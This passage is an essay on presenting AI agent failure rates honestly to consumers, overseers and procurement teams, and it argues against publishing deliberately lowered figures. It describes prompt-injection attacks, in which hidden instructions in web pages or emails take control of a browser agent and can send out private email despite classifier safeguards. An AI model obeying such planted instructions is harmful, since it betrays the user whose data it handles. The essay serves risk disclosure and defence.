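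### Showing a false number to correct the weight

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri and colleagues propose changing the stated probability itself, which goes further than any of these formats. They would display a true failure rate of 1% as about 0.16%.

The argument for adjusting the stated probability is that people should act on the true risk, and an accurate number may not lead them to. With Nizri and colleagues' weighting parameter of 0.71, a person who reads "1%" gives it a weight of 0.036, but one who reads "0.16%" gives it a weight of about 0.01. If every dollar counts equally, a shop owner who reads "0.16%" would pay about $2 for the check, which matches the expected loss. In the experiments, people's actions followed the corrected predictions more closely than the calibrated ones. Developers also can't avoid influencing readers, since every format affects how large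 a risk seems.

The objection is that 0.16% is false and will harm anyone who treats it as true. An owner who multiplies 0.16% by $200 gets an expected loss of 32 cents per order and turns down a check that costs $1.50. Over 1,000 orders, the owner saves $1,500 on checks but loses about $2,000 to failures. The correction does the most harm to accountants and procurement teams, because they are the readers most likely to use the number in a calculation.

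Stating a 1% chance of failure as 0.16% also fails people who ignore small risks. An owner who might have paid attention to 1% has less reason to notice 0.16%. Experienced users often give rare failures too little weight already, and the lower figure would lead them to give these failures even less.

If developers lowered their stated failure rates to offset customers' overweighting of small probabilities, customers could not rely on those rates to compare products. For example, one agent might fail on 1% of orders but have a stated rate of about 0.17%, while a competing agent fails on 0.5% and its developer reports that rate accurately. The first agent would appear to fail a third as often as its competitor, although it actually fails twice as often. A developer with a poor product would also have a strong incentive to claim that its customers overweight probabilities, because this would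 justify stating a lower rate.

The size of the correction also depends on the disputed choice of curve. If the developer used Prelec's curve with his suggested values, it would state a true 1% chance of failure as about 0.003%, or 1 in 36,000. Nizri and colleagues suggest fitting their parameter to particular subjects or groups of people. That might improve the correction, but different customers would then see different failure rates for the same agent.

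If a developer stated a 1% failure rate as 0.16% to offset customers' overweighting of small probabilities, customers would eventually notice. At a true rate of 0.16%, the chance of ten or more failures in 1,000 orders is below one in 100,000, so a customer who saw ten would conclude that the developer had lied. The method also works only on customers who don't know about it, because those told in advance could convert 0.16% back to 1% and overweight it as before.

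A developer can avoid this problem by changing the format while keeping the number. It could draw 100 small squares and colour one of them red. Ancker and colleagues found that such pictures can make a probability seem smaller than a number does if they show the cases in which nothing went wrong. A picture of the red square alone makes it seem larger. The picture of all 100 squares will still work if the developer openly tells Ben that it shows every order so that he can see how many succeed.

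A developer can manipulate people even with honest formats, by testing 20 of them and publishing the one that causes the least worry. The developer should instead choose the format that helps the most people draw correct conclusions, for example about how many wrong orders to expect in a year.

### One disclosure for three readers

Anthropic's announcement about its browser agent is unusually detailed, but every reader gets the same chart. Consumers, overseers and procurement teams make different decisions, so they need different versions of it.

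The consumer has to decide what to let the agent do:

> Some web pages and emails contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. In our tests, 14 of every 1,000 attacks succeeded and 986 failed. We don't know how many attacks the agent will encounter when you use it. A successful attack could send your private emails to a stranger, so we recommend not giving the agent access to accounts that hold information you need to protect.

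This version keeps the true rate, makes clear that it is per attack, and describes a possible harm. It ends with a precaution because otherwise the reader could only worry or stop using the agent. In one study that Ancker and colleagues describe, a disease also seemed less likely to people who had read how they could reduce the risk.

The overseer has to catch the attacks that succeed. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan web content for hidden instructions, so an attack that gets through is one that they failed to stop. The overseer should learn this before starting work:

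> In tests, 14 of every 1,000 attacks succeeded despite our automatic checks. Even if you see no alert, the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. You can check for actions that the user didn't request, such as sending an email to an unfamiliar address.

A second message should appear during the work, when the agent has just read an outside page and is about to do something that would be hard to undo:

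> The agent wants to send an email after reading a page from an unknown website. Did the user ask for this?

The overseer needs the second message because experience gradually replaces the description. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) report in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that the description-experience gap averages 13.3 percentage points for outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. After hundreds of harmless emails, an overseer may treat the risk as negligible even though they read the rate on the first day.

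Reminders can lose their effect in the same way. Hertwig and Wulff quote a visitor to Seoul who read a news alert about a North Korean missile test and found the hotel's breakfast buffet full of unconcerned guests. North Korea had conducted 147 such tests by March 2020. A warning that appears before every email would soon become as easy to ignore, so the agent should show it only when the risk is higher than usual. This is only a reasonable guess. General warnings had mixed effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments, and a question about a specific action may work differently.

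The procurement team has to estimate the risk for its own company, so it needs the test conditions:

| Item | Disclosure for a procurement team |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Chrome extension, with improved safeguards, November 2025 |
| Attacker | Automated and adaptive, using known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment |
| Result | 1.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Without the improved safeguards | 7.6% with the original safeguards, 8.0% with none |
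| Sample | About 2,200 to 3,200 attempts |
| Uncertainty | About 0.9% to 1.9% if attempts are independent, wider if they are not |
| Outside the test | How often customers meet attacks, and what a successful attack costs them |
| Data to attach | Results for each environment, and the rule for counting an attack as successful |

The results for each environment could change the decision. In 2,200 attempts, a rate of 1.4% means about 31 successful attacks. If these were spread evenly over 22 environments, the average would describe each of them fairly well. If all 31 occurred in one environment, the success rate would be 31% there and zero everywhere else. A company whose websites resemble that environment should not buy the agent based on the 1.4% average.

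The team also needs to know whether the test attacks came from people or an automated system. Anthropic writes that human security researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. A bank that expects skilled criminals should therefore treat 1.4% as optimistic and ask for results from human testers. Its contract should require new figures whenever the developer changes the model or the safeguards.

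### Testing the wording before publishing it

Drug leaflets show that a mandatory format can spread a bad idea. European law requires every medicine to come with a leaflet that presents side effects in clear and understandable terms. Yet the guidelines for these leaflets recommended frequency terms that, according to Webster and colleagues, had no empirical basis at the time. If a regulator required AI developers to describe failures as "rare" or "very rare", customers would probably misread those terms too.

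Regulators can instead require developers to show that readers understand the disclosure. Yang and colleagues describe a test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with 710 consumers. About 98% understood that they should give the first dose, and 90% that they should call emergency services immediately. Only 81% understood the full sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling, a weakness that an average score would have hidden.

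One question for testing the consumer disclosure above could be, "In 1,000 ordinary tasks, how many times will an attacker take control of the agent?" The correct answer is that the disclosure doesn't provide enough information to tell. If most people answer "14", the developer has to rewrite the disclosure. Someone outside the company should set the questions and the pass mark, because the developer profits if customers think the rate is lower than it is.

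Passing such a test wouldn't prove that customers make better decisions. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of regulated drug information, and none directly showed that the information reduced medication errors or harm to patients. AI developers could check behaviour more easily than drug companies can. For example, they could randomly assign customers to different versions and compare how many customers with confidential email restrict the agent's access to it.
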